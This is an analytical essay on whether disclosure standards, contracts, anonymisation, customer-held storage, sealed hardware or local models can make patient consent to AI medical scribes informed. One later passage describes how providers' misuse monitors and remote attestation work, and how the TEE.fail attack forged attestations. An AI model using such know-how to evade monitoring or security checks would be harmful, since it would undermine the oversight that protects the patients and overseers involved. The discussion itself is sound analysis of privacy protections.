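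Not every condition is coercive. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* defends requiring people who join a study to donate leftover samples for future research. Most uses of such samples are innocuous, and researchers can tell participants about the sensitive ones and let them opt out. A clinic could make a similar case for requiring electronic records, because it can hardly operate without them. Its case for requiring an AI scribe is weaker while its doctors can still type. The case might be stronger for a doctor whose disability makes typing difficult, but the clinic could then offer the patient another doctor.

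Refusing also has to be reasonably easy. If it means waiting six weeks for another appointment, many patients will agree to a recording they don't want. The clinic can help by asking when the patient books, so she doesn't have to refuse her doctor in person. Pupils and employees often have fewer options. A pupil whose school runs every essay through an AI service can't easily submit one on different terms, and even with a frank notice he would have little choice about what happens to it.

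The patient may also want to refuse only part of the recording. She could let the scribe record the discussion of her knee and ask the doctor to pause it before she mentions her drinking. She can make that choice without knowing which company would have received the rest.

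## Whether disclosure standards would supply the missing facts

The clinic with the frank notice could write it only because it had questioned its vendor first. Few two-doctor practices have time for that, and a vendor with thousands of customers would rather not answer each one separately. A disclosure standard, meaning a fixed form or list of facts that a company completes once for everyone, could spare both sides this work. It would help the clinic only if the answers covered some of the patient's six questions, which range from who receives the recording to who is responsible for harm. Someone would also have to check the answers and correct them when a company changed its terms.

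### A form that vendors fill in

American cities already use such a form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, began in 2023, when San José was asking vendors for more information about privacy and data use, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. In March 2024 the coalition published standard contract clauses and its AI FactSheet, which vendors complete while a public agency is deciding what to buy. A 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, co-written by someone who worked on AI for San José, compared part of the form to nutrition facts on food.

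In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed copies of the form that agencies had received. The form has 23 open-ended questions. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group.

Vendors did best at describing their products' intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 forms got top marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, for answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, though most of these mentioned some measure of performance without giving a figure. One vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which a buyer would want to know but which does not measure mistakes in the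 reports.

The coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising and worried that competitors would read them. Even willing vendors often couldn't answer questions about training data, because they had built their products on another company's model and the provider had never told them what the data contained. Some vendors suggested ready-made answers for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". These answers would work well for facts about a model's training but less well for data retention, because two vendors that use the same model can have different agreements with its provider.

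Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it handles bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who does the reviewing and when. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on these forms alone, and suggest adding independent audits and trial runs. A city with a privacy officer can ask such follow-up questions, but a small clinic may have nobody to do it. All the vendors studied had chosen to work with a group that promotes disclosure, so others may well reveal less.

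For a patient, the larger problem is that the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has no questions about recipients, retention, subprocessors or liability. It has questions about how the vendor trained the system, how often the vendor adds training data and updates the model, and whether customers can stay on the old version. Under data protection, vendors list the frameworks they follow and the certificates they hold. A vendor could answer every question fully and still leave the clinic unable to say where a recording goes.

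Adding those questions would be easy. The American Psychiatric Association's questionnaire for scribe developers covered storage and training, and the HECVAT, a questionnaire that American universities send to software vendors, has questions about which third parties can access the university's data and why. Verification is harder. The GovAI Coalition mainly checks that vendors have filled in every box, and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

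### What model providers must document in Europe

If vendors can't answer because model providers haven't told them, the obvious remedy is to require the providers to tell them. The EU's AI Act does this for large, general-purpose models. Their providers must give documentation to each "downstream" company that builds the model into a product, such as the vendor of an AI scribe.

The European Union's *Annex XII* requires the documentation to cover at least the tasks the model is meant for, its size and architecture, the format of its inputs and outputs, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Almost all of this describes the model. A scribe vendor can learn from it the largest audio file the model accepts, but not what the provider does with the file afterwards.

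*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), which is voluntary for providers, turns the list into a Model Documentation Form and marks who may see each entry. One of the tick boxes for the origin of training data is "User data", and downstream companies can see it. Only regulators can see how the provider selected the data, or what it did to detect personal data it should not have used. The vendor can therefore learn that some users' data went into the model, but not whose. It can't tell whether its own clinics' transcripts will go into the next one. The form has no entry for how long the provider keeps customers' prompts or who else receives them.

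A vendor can ask for more information, and the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* of the code normally gives signatories 14 days to provide what a downstream company needs to understand the model's abilities and limits and to comply with the AI Act. This commitment may not cover a scribe vendor that asks how long data is retained so that its clinics can comply with the GDPR.

The code's rules on updating are better. Signatories must keep the documentation current and store old versions for ten years after the model's release. If model providers had to do the same with their retention policies, a clinic could easily find out what Anthropic's rule was on a given day in June 2026. Signatories check the accuracy of their own documents, though the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, can demand to see them.

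*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines the same documentation from the position of a company that builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's model. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software and compliance teams and found that downstream companies receive only a subset of what regulators can see, which leaves the employer and then the applicant without the missing information too. For high-risk systems like this one, the AI Act expects the companies to specify in a written agreement what information they need. It also encourages the AI Office to publish template terms, which the Office had not done when the paper was written. Punzi and colleagues focus on evidence about how the tool ranks people, but the same agreement could state how long the model provider keeps a CV.

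An employer can at least map its own part of the process. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang tested a method for this on a recruitment tool at a large public organisation in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026). They draw each piece of information as a point and each decision or transformation as an arrow, and any arrow can be expanded into a more detailed diagram. The method traces how an organisation reaches a decision, not where its vendor forwards data. A clinic could still adapt it, but a vendor that explains nothing would appear as a single arrow that can't be expanded.

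### Public summaries of training data

The AI Act also requires model providers to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists user data among the sources the summary must cover, and explains that the amount of detail varies by source to protect trade secrets. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, providers must report whether they used data from people's interactions with the model or with their other services, such as email.

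A summary of whether a provider trains on user data partly answers the patient's question about training, but only for the model as a whole. Suppose a provider trains on chats from its free consumer app but promises business customers that it will never train on theirs. It would truthfully report that it uses user data. A patient whose clinic has the business contract might then refuse a tool that was never going to train on her visit. A patient whose clinic signed up for the free app by mistake would read the same summary, though her visit could be used for training.

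Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from the major providers that had released updated models. The duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026, and older models have until August 2027 to comply.

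California's equivalent, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. OpenAI's statement lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its sources. Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services and acknowledged that some datasets include personal information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's statement as the most detailed of the three. A patient could read all three and still not know whether any of these companies would train on her doctor's notes.

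### Lists of components

A bill of materials lists the parts in a product. Software companies started using them so that when someone found a flaw in a widely used component, customers could quickly check whether their software contained that component. Newer versions of the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also list AI models and the datasets used to train them.

These lists mostly cover what went into the product, not the data customers put through it. SPDX has an optional field for whether a model uses sensitive personal information in training or operation. For an AI scribe the answer would be yes, which the clinic already knows. CycloneDX is more useful because it lets a company list the outside services its product calls, which way data flows and how sensitive that data is. A vendor that completed this part honestly would tell the clinic who most of the recipients are, but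 not how long each keeps the recording.

Software can generate much of a component list automatically, so the list may be more reliable than a form that the marketing department fills in. That advantage is smaller for a model that runs on another company's servers, because the vendor's tools can record the model's name but can't inspect it. Companies also tend to issue a new list only with each new version of the product. If a model provider kept data for longer without changing the model, the vendor would have no reason to issue a new list.

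### Privacy labels

Some disclosures are meant for the people whose data is collected. Since December 2020, Apple has shown a privacy label for each app in its store, and Google added a similar one in 2022. Developers fill in the labels themselves, stating what types of data the app collects and why.

A short, standard layout seems to help readers. In an online experiment with 764 people, Patrick Kelley and colleagues (2010) found that readers got answers faster and more accurately from standardised privacy tables than from ordinary policies. But the disclosures must also be accurate. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues (2022) tested 1,759 iPhone apps from the British store. Of those whose developers claimed to collect no data, 80% contained tracking software and 69% contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened. In 2023, Mozilla compared Google's labels for 40 popular apps with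 the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them.

Developers sometimes get these labels wrong without meaning to mislead. Tianshi Li and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 iPhone developers about making the labels and found that developers misunderstood Apple's definitions and didn't always know what the third-party code in their apps collected. The vendors in the FactSheet study had the same difficulty with other companies' models.

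An accurate label could still omit most of the chain behind an AI scribe. Under Google's rules, a developer doesn't have to declare data as shared if it goes to a service provider that processes it on the developer's behalf. The transcription service, the cloud host and the model provider could all qualify as service providers, so the vendor could truthfully declare that it shares no data. Apple doesn't count data as collected if the developer and its partners can access it only for as long as they need to answer the request. The patient is also unlikely to see the label, because the app is on the doctor's phone. A clinic could post the label in the waiting room, but the vendor's list of subprocessors would be more useful.

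### Notices that AI is in use

Several legislatures take a simpler approach and require organisations to tell people that they are using AI. Since January 2025, Californian clinics that send patients AI-written messages about their health have had to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in a health service or treatment. Illinois therapists must also say what they use it for. In the EU, the AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system on them.

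Even a doctor who knows nothing about the vendor can give these notices. They make secret recording harder and give the patient a chance to ask questions, but they include almost none of the information the patient might ask for.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to tell applicants in the city at least ten business days before using such a tool, and to publish an annual bias audit. Employers must also disclose the type and source of the data and their retention policy, either on their website or within 30 days of a written request. The law shows that a legislature can require AI disclosures to cover data storage.

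But the law has been hard to enforce. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many employers had broken the law, because employers have considerable discretion over whether it covers their own tool. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

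### Records that software can read

A clinic that asks for consent needs a record of what it told each patient. ISO/IEC TS 27560, an international specification from 2023, sets out a structure for such records, with fields for the notice the person saw, the purposes, types of data, recipients, storage location, retention period and how to withdraw consent. The clinic can give the patient a copy as a receipt.

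In principle, this format answers more of the patient's questions than any of the other proposals. But the clinic fills it in, and a clinic that doesn't know the recipients can enter "our AI supplier". The record would then look complete without telling the patient who receives the data. The format also wouldn't stop software from recording consent that nobody gave, which the lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare alleges happened.

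Structured consent records would be much more useful than free-text notes when a vendor changes its terms. Suppose a vendor raises its retention period from zero to 30 days. A clinic with structured records could search for every patient who agreed under the old terms and ask only those patients again. If each chart had only a line of free text, staff would have to open the charts one by one.

IEEE 7012, a newer standard, reverses the usual arrangement. The individual's software proposes privacy terms, chosen from a list that an independent organisation publishes, and the company accepts or refuses them. Both keep a copy. A patient might propose that the clinic use her data only to provide the service she asked for. She wouldn't need to study the vendor's suppliers, but the clinic would, because it couldn't honestly accept her terms without seeing the data flows.

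An earlier attempt at machine-readable privacy policies went badly. P3P, a web standard from 2002, let sites publish their privacy practices in a form that browsers could compare with users' preferences. Internet Explorer blocked some cookies from sites without a suitable policy, but it could not check whether a policy was true. In 2010 Pedro Leon and colleagues examined the short form of these policies on 33,139 websites and found errors in about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid policy, which circulated online as a way to stop the browser from blocking their cookies.

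The Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data, has had more success in California, where the law requires businesses to honour it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the signal. IEEE 7012 would need similar legal backing, or at least courts willing to treat the accepted terms as a contract.

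### Who reads a notice

Disclosing accurate facts does not make consent informed if people don't read them. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need about 201 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site she visited. Yannis Bakos and colleagues (2014) tracked visits by 48,154 households to software companies' sites and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement.

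In an experiment published online in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all the students missed clauses that would give their data to the US National Security Agency and their first-born child to the company. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies.

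Shorter notices may not solve this. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton (2016) showed people either an ordinary privacy notice or a simplified one, then asked them intimate questions. Simplification made little difference to what people understood or were willing to reveal. Kelley's tables succeeded in a different kind of test. Kelley's participants had to look up specific answers, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton's could ignore the notice, as people usually do.

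All this evidence comes from people at computers who wanted to get on with something else. A patient whose doctor tells her three facts aloud can't scroll past them. In the New York survey, fewer patients accepted the AI scribe after the longer description, so at least some people took in the extra facts and changed their minds. But the survey was about the scribe, so they probably paid more attention than they would in a clinic.

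### Three gaps in data transparency laws

Shen and colleagues argue that laws requiring disclosure of training data tend to fail in three places, and California's AB 2013 is their main example.

Shen and colleagues call the mismatch between a law's purpose and the disclosures it requires the specification gap. A legislative committee supported AB 2013 so that Californians could make informed choices about AI products. During the bill's passage, opponents objected to revealing trade secrets, and lawmakers reduced the required "description" of the training data to "a high-level summary". A person who wants to know whether a company trained on her data needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a document and learn whether the training set contains it. Neither AB 2013 nor the AI Act requires that. Testing the model from outside is no substitute, because a model can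 absorb a document without ever reproducing it.

AB 2013 requires disclosure, but it is hard to make companies comply truthfully. The law names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas the EU can fine a model provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Individuals can sue only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which few patients could show. A developer that describes its data fully may also attract copyright and privacy claims, so a vague description can be cheaper. The developer xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

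Food labels, the model for many of these proposals, have had the same problem. Shen and colleagues recount that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped such sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. An inspector can check a vitamin claim by testing the product in a laboratory, but would need access to the vendor's systems to check a claim about deleted audio.

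Even a true and complete disclosure may change nothing, a problem known as the outcome gap. Disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if readers understand it, have a better product to switch to, and would hurt the company enough by leaving. If every vendor of AI scribes keeps audio for a month, a patient who learns this can only refuse the tool. Companies can also respond unhelpfully. After the US required sesame on allergen labels, more products listed it, because a manufacturer risks less by declaring an ingredient than by omitting it. A scribe vendor could similarly reserve the right to train on every recording, just in case, and patients of clinics whose recordings it never used would worry needlessly.

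Shen and colleagues discuss training data, but their analysis applies at least as well to the data customers send in. The specification gap is the widest of the three gaps for customer data, since most of the proposals contain no questions about it.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the problem is mandated disclosure itself. In "The Failure of Mandated Disclosure" (2011) and their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they examine disclosure rules for loans, medical treatment, online contracts and much else, and conclude that such rules rarely achieve what lawmakers want.

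They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the facts that matter, companies report them accurately, and people read them, understand them and use them to decide better. Many people would rather not study an unfamiliar subject to make one decision. A single disclosure can contain too much to absorb, and even short, simple ones accumulate. A patient at her first appointment may sign a privacy notice, a treatment consent and a payment form before anyone mentions an AI scribe.

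They also think disclosure can do harm. Lawmakers like it because it costs the government little and seems to respect people's choices, so it can replace rules that would protect people better. A company can also point to its disclosure when something goes wrong. For example, an AI vendor that publishes a list of forty subprocessors could tell a patient after a leak that the information was available all along.

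The usual reply is that experts can read disclosures and advise others. Shen and colleagues want laws to support intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and charities, who can turn technical documents into advice. They recommend a standard format and a single website where every company files its answers, so that an expert can compare them. By examining only 40 labels, Mozilla showed that many of Google's were unreliable. Mostly specialist websites, rather than patients or clients, worked out what Microsoft's notices about Claude meant for the company's customers.

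Regulators can use a published statement too. In 2023 the FTC accused the online counselling service BetterHelp of giving clients' health information to Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. The case rested on the alleged broken promises, not on how many clients had studied the privacy policy.

This reply is persuasive, but it defends disclosure as a way to discipline companies, not as a way to inform consent. A patient who has never heard of her clinic's vendor may be safer because a regulator once caught it in a lie, but her consent is no better informed. Experts also need specific claims to check, such as "we delete audio after 30 days", because hardly anything a company does could falsify "we share data with trusted partners".

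For consent, the most useful intermediary is the clinic. It chooses the vendor, can compare several, and talks to the patient when she decides. A standard written for clinics could therefore be several pages long and still work, provided the clinic reads it and tells the patient the few facts that might lead a reasonable person to refuse. A hospital group could assign this to one person, and a professional association could do it for small practices.

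The table compares the proposals as they stand. None of them would tell the patient who has to compensate her if the recording leaks.

| Proposal | Which of the patient's questions it answers | Who checks the answers | How it stays current |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | Training, in part; changes, but only to the model | The coalition, mainly for completeness | No fixed schedule |
| AI Act documentation for vendors | Training, through a tick box for user data | The model provider; the AI Office can ask to see it | Providers that signed the code update it and keep old versions for ten years |
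| AI Act public summary | Training, for the model as a whole | The AI Office, since August 2026 | The provider revises it after further training |
| California's AB 2013 | Training, in general terms | No assigned agency | A new summary for each substantial change to the system |
| AI bill of materials | Recipients, if the vendor lists outside services | Usually nobody | A new list with each product version |
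| App privacy label | Use, by type of data | The developer; outside researchers occasionally | The developer edits it |
| Notice of AI use | Use, in a few words; retention too under New York City's hiring law | A regulator, often only after a complaint | Seldom needs changing, because it contains so little |
| ISO/IEC TS 27560 consent record | Recipients, use and retention, if the clinic knows them | Nobody, unless there is an audit or dispute | The clinic adds an entry when consent changes |
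| IEEE 7012 privacy terms | None directly; the patient sets limits on use and sharing | Nobody, unless there is a dispute | The two sides agree new terms |

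## Limiting what vendors can do with the data instead of describing it

Even an honest, complete form would leave the patient with a chain of companies to think about. A clinic could instead promise her limits on what happens to the data: "Nobody keeps your recording, nobody trains AI on it, and it never leaves this system." If that is true, she has little reason to care which company transcribes the visit. The limits work without a list of the companies because they apply to every company in the chain, including those the clinic has never heard of. They can also survive some changes, such as the vendor replacing its cloud host.

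The clinic still needs a reason to believe that the data stays within the boundary the vendor describes. A doctor who repeats this claim from the vendor's brochure may unknowingly give a false assurance. A patient may also misunderstand the wording, taking "this system" to mean the computer on the desk when the vendor means its own cloud account and whatever the model provider runs. The ways of enforcing a boundary differ mainly in how much the clinic has to trust the vendor.

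### Contracts and audits

A contract is the cheapest way to limit what a vendor can do with data, but it requires the most trust. The vendor promises not to train on recordings, to delete them by a certain date and to hold its suppliers to similar terms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's data processing addenda make each company liable for its subprocessors' failings only up to the agreement's limits on liability. Software companies often set that limit at about a year's fees. If two doctors each pay $100 a month for an AI scribe, the most they could recover together might be $2,400, which may not cover the cost of writing to their patients after a leak.

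Audits provide some evidence that a vendor keeps its promises. In a typical security audit, an accountant tests a sample of the vendor's controls over several months. The audit can show that the vendor has a deletion procedure and followed it in the sampled cases, but not that it deleted a particular recording. A court can also override a promise to delete data, as OpenAI's customers found in 2025.

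The patient usually can't enforce the contract, because she isn't a party to it. The EU's standard clauses for sending data abroad let the people whose data is sent enforce many of the terms, and a clinic could ask its vendor for a similar clause.

### Removing names before sending anything

A clinic can also reduce what the vendor receives. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details in text. Anyone can download it, so a clinic could run it on its own computer to replace names and addresses with placeholders. The clinic could then send the masked text to a larger model and restore the names when the draft note comes back. This protects the patient somewhat even if the vendor breaks its promises.

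The filter works on text, so the clinic would first have to transcribe the visit itself, because a voice can identify the speaker. It would also miss things. Suppose a transcript mentions 20 identifying details and a filter catches each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so roughly one transcript in three would still contain at least one. (The 98% is an assumption for illustration, not a result for OpenAI's filter.)

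Even a perfect filter would leave the story itself, which can identify a patient or a lawyer's client. Language models make this easier. Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) had models infer traits such as location and income from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and common anonymisation tools did little to prevent this.

### Storage that the customer controls

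Anthropic and OpenAI both announced systems in 2026 that let the customer, meaning the company that buys access to the model, keep the data the provider needs to detect misuse. For a clinic's AI scribe, that company is normally the vendor, so the transcripts would be stored in the vendor's cloud account, not the clinic's.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing began rolling out in phases on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an AI consultancy, describes how it works, based on OpenAI's guide for developers:

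1. Automatic classifiers check each request as it arrives.
2. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage.
3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copies.

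Automated systems then look for patterns across related exchanges and raise an alert if they find one. OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can investigate. OpenAI's staff don't see the content unless the customer shares it, perhaps to appeal. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

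Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has a similar structure. The customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyber weapons or signs of stolen passwords. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor answers, according to Pogorelec, and the customer's security team takes over. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and keeps the data in its own environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

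The main benefit for patients is that the model provider no longer holds a readable archive of visits that its staff might open, thieves might steal or a court might order it to hand over. But patients still can't truthfully be told that nobody keeps their recording because, as Convective points out, the retention has moved into the customer's storage. Under OpenAI's design, a visit that triggers a classifier can leave a 30-day record, which a court could order the scribe vendor to produce.

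The customer's encryption keys also protect less than they seem to, because the monitoring system has to decrypt content to check it for misuse. The customer's logs may show that the system opened a file, but not what it did with the contents. With OpenAI's system, the customer has to trust that only a category and a severity reach OpenAI. With Anthropic's, the customer has to trust Anthropic or the cloud provider to run the monitoring as described. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the company's central claim, and that OpenAI planned a white paper for September. The paper could explain the design, but it couldn't prove what is running on OpenAI's servers.

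A clinic should also ask which protections its vendor has turned on. Anthropic's customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the system while using only part of it. OpenAI reserves the right, with written notice, to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. It would then keep those customers' content in its own encrypted logs.

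### Sealed hardware that can prove what it runs

Remote attestation replaces some of this trust with a test. It uses processors that can run a program in a sealed, encrypted area of memory, which even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending a transcript, the vendor's software checks the program in that area:

1. It sends the server a random number.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program in the sealed area. It signs the fingerprint, the random number and a new encryption key, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
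3. The vendor's software checks that the signature is genuine, that the random number is the one it sent and that the fingerprint matches an approved program.
4. Only then does it send the transcript, encrypted so that only the sealed area can open it.

Changing the program, even by adding one line that saves transcripts, would change its fingerprint, and the vendor's software would then not send anything.

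On 25 November OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which works this way, with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted in isolated hardware whose security others can verify. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* that the product is in alpha and has no public price. The computing overhead may be modest. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on Nvidia's H100 chips and found that the protected mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7%.

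A fingerprint shows which program is running but not whether that program is harmless. Someone independent has to read the code and confirm that it produces the published fingerprint. Apple set up its Private Cloud Compute service this way in 2024. It publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and its devices send data only to servers running software listed in a public log. Every update needs a new inspection, or customers have to trust the provider's word about what changed. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's private infrastructure, lists software updates, incidents, appeals and the exact boundary of the trusted area as unsolved problems.

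The hardware can fail as well. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read traffic between the processor and its memory and extract keys that let them forge attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not the company that runs the data centre. Attestation therefore greatly reduces the number of people a clinic has to trust, but not to zero.

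It also protects data only while the data is inside the sealed area. The vendor could run the model in perfect isolation and then store the finished note on an ordinary server for years. An agent that sends a web search from inside the sealed area also sends the patient's details out.

### A model on the clinic's own computer

If the clinic runs the transcription and drafting models itself, it doesn't have to rely on a vendor's promise about what happens to the recording. It can disconnect the computer from the internet and check that the tool still works, which a two-doctor practice can do without reading code. The terms can't change overnight either, because the model stays the same until somebody at the clinic replaces it.

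Running the software locally takes hardware and staff time, and probably lowers quality, since the clinic can't run the most capable commercial models. The clinic also takes over the vendor's security work, which a small practice may do badly. A stolen laptop with a year of recordings on it would be worse for patients than a well-run cloud service that deleted them after a day. Local software can also expose data outside the clinic if it sends error reports to its maker, copies files to an online backup or lets a support engineer log in remotely.

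The table shows how far each approach would answer the patient's questions.

| The patient's question | Contract and audit | Names removed first | Customer-held storage | Sealed hardware | Clinic's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the recording? | Companies bound by similar terms | The same companies, without most identifying details | The same companies, but the model provider keeps no copy | The sealed program, then whoever gets its output | Nobody outside the clinic |
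| For what use? | Uses the contract allows | Not settled | The task and misuse checks | Whatever the inspected program does | Whatever the clinic decides |
| For how long? | The promised period | Not settled | Often 30 days, in the customer's account | No longer than the task, if the program saves nothing | As long as the clinic decides |
| Does it train models? | No, if the contract forbids it | Possibly, without names | No, under the provider's terms | No, if the program can't do it | Only if the clinic does it |
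| What happens when terms change? | Depends on the notice clause | The filter still applies | The provider can change or withdraw the option | Changed software has a new fingerprint | Nothing, until the clinic updates the model |
| Who answers for harm? | The vendor, up to a limit | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Mainly the clinic |

Most of these engineering methods can make a leak less likely, but they leave open who bears the harm if one happens.

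### Duties that don't depend on the patient's agreement

The law can also set limits that apply whatever the patient agreed to. In "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016), Jack Balkin compares online companies that collect personal data to doctors and lawyers, because people depend on all of them, reveal a lot to them and can't easily monitor them. He argues that such companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as a trustee does. In a later article he adds that these duties must "run with the data", so a company may share data only with others that accept them. A transcription company three vendors down the chain from the clinic would then owe the patient loyalty, even if the company and the patient had never heard of each other.

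Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a similar rule in "A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law" (2021). They would forbid companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trusted them. A scribe vendor could still keep audio for a day to correct errors in a note, but it would struggle to justify selling an insurer a list of patients who sounded depressed, even if the consent form allowed it.

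Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that a duty of loyalty to users would work. In "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019), they point out that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from data practices that harm users. They also fear that a vague duty of loyalty would distract lawmakers from reducing the power of dominant platforms. The conflict of interest seems less severe for a scribe vendor that earns its money from subscriptions than for a social network that sells advertising, but it grows once the vendor's recordings become valuable for training.

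A law can also make companies pay for harm regardless of consent. Under the GDPR, a person harmed by unlawful processing can claim compensation from the controller or from a processor that broke its own duties. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, she can recover the full amount from any one of them, and they divide the cost among themselves. She can sue the clinic without first working out which company in the chain lost her recording. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU Court of Justice held that the controller has to prove its security was adequate, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

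The GDPR requires companies to pay compensation only if they broke its rules. Danielle Citron went further in "Reservoirs of Danger" (2007), arguing that companies with large databases should pay for leaks even if they were careful, much as English law made a landowner pay when his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Such a rule would give the clinic a reason to learn where its recordings go. If the clinic bought insurance, its insurer would want to know too, and could use more expertise than a practice manager has to question vendors.

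Finally, legislatures can ban a use. The EU's AI Act forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and employees can't waive the ban by signing a form. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, bars companies from selling sensitive data even with the person's consent. It exempts health information that HIPAA covers, so it is more likely to apply to a wellness app than to a clinic.

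### What the limits cost, and who can afford them

Bans and loyalty duties may seem paternalistic. A patient might be glad to let a vendor train on her visits, particularly if current scribes handle her accent badly, and a total ban on training would stop her from helping. This is a good reason to allow some uses if the patient agrees to a separate request. It is a weaker argument against banning the sale of recordings to advertisers, since few patients would want such sales or could realistically negotiate over them with a company they have never met. The limits also apply to the company, so the patient may still tell anyone she likes about her own health.

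Money is a more practical difficulty. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers, including banks, law firms and health companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a security group that includes the largest American banks spent months on the design. A family doctor had no comparable influence and may not qualify for zero retention. Her best hope is that a scribe vendor buys the protection once for thousands of clinics. OpenAI named one such vendor, Abridge, among the companies helping to shape its system. Abridge's scribe is the subject of several of the lawsuits over recorded visits.

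If only a few providers can afford sealed hardware and elaborate monitoring, strict limits could drive smaller vendors out and leave more recordings with the same three cloud companies. Vendors can reduce this risk by renting suitable hardware instead of building it, or by using models that anyone can download. Even so, a legislator who cared about competition would probably start with rules that cost little to follow, such as short retention periods and a ban on training, before requiring attestation.

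Limits on data retention are hardest to reconcile with monitoring for misuse, because some attacks show up only across several requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observes that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something from earlier activity. A literal promise that nobody keeps anything therefore rules out monitoring across requests.

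Providers could exempt products that only write medical notes, since attackers are unlikely to plan a break-in during a medical appointment. But Anthropic reports that some misuse involves credentials stolen from its business customers, and someone who stole a scribe vendor's credentials might use the model for anything. Customer-held storage looks like a reasonable compromise, provided the clinic describes it accurately: "Our supplier keeps encrypted copies for up to 30 days so that software can check for misuse."

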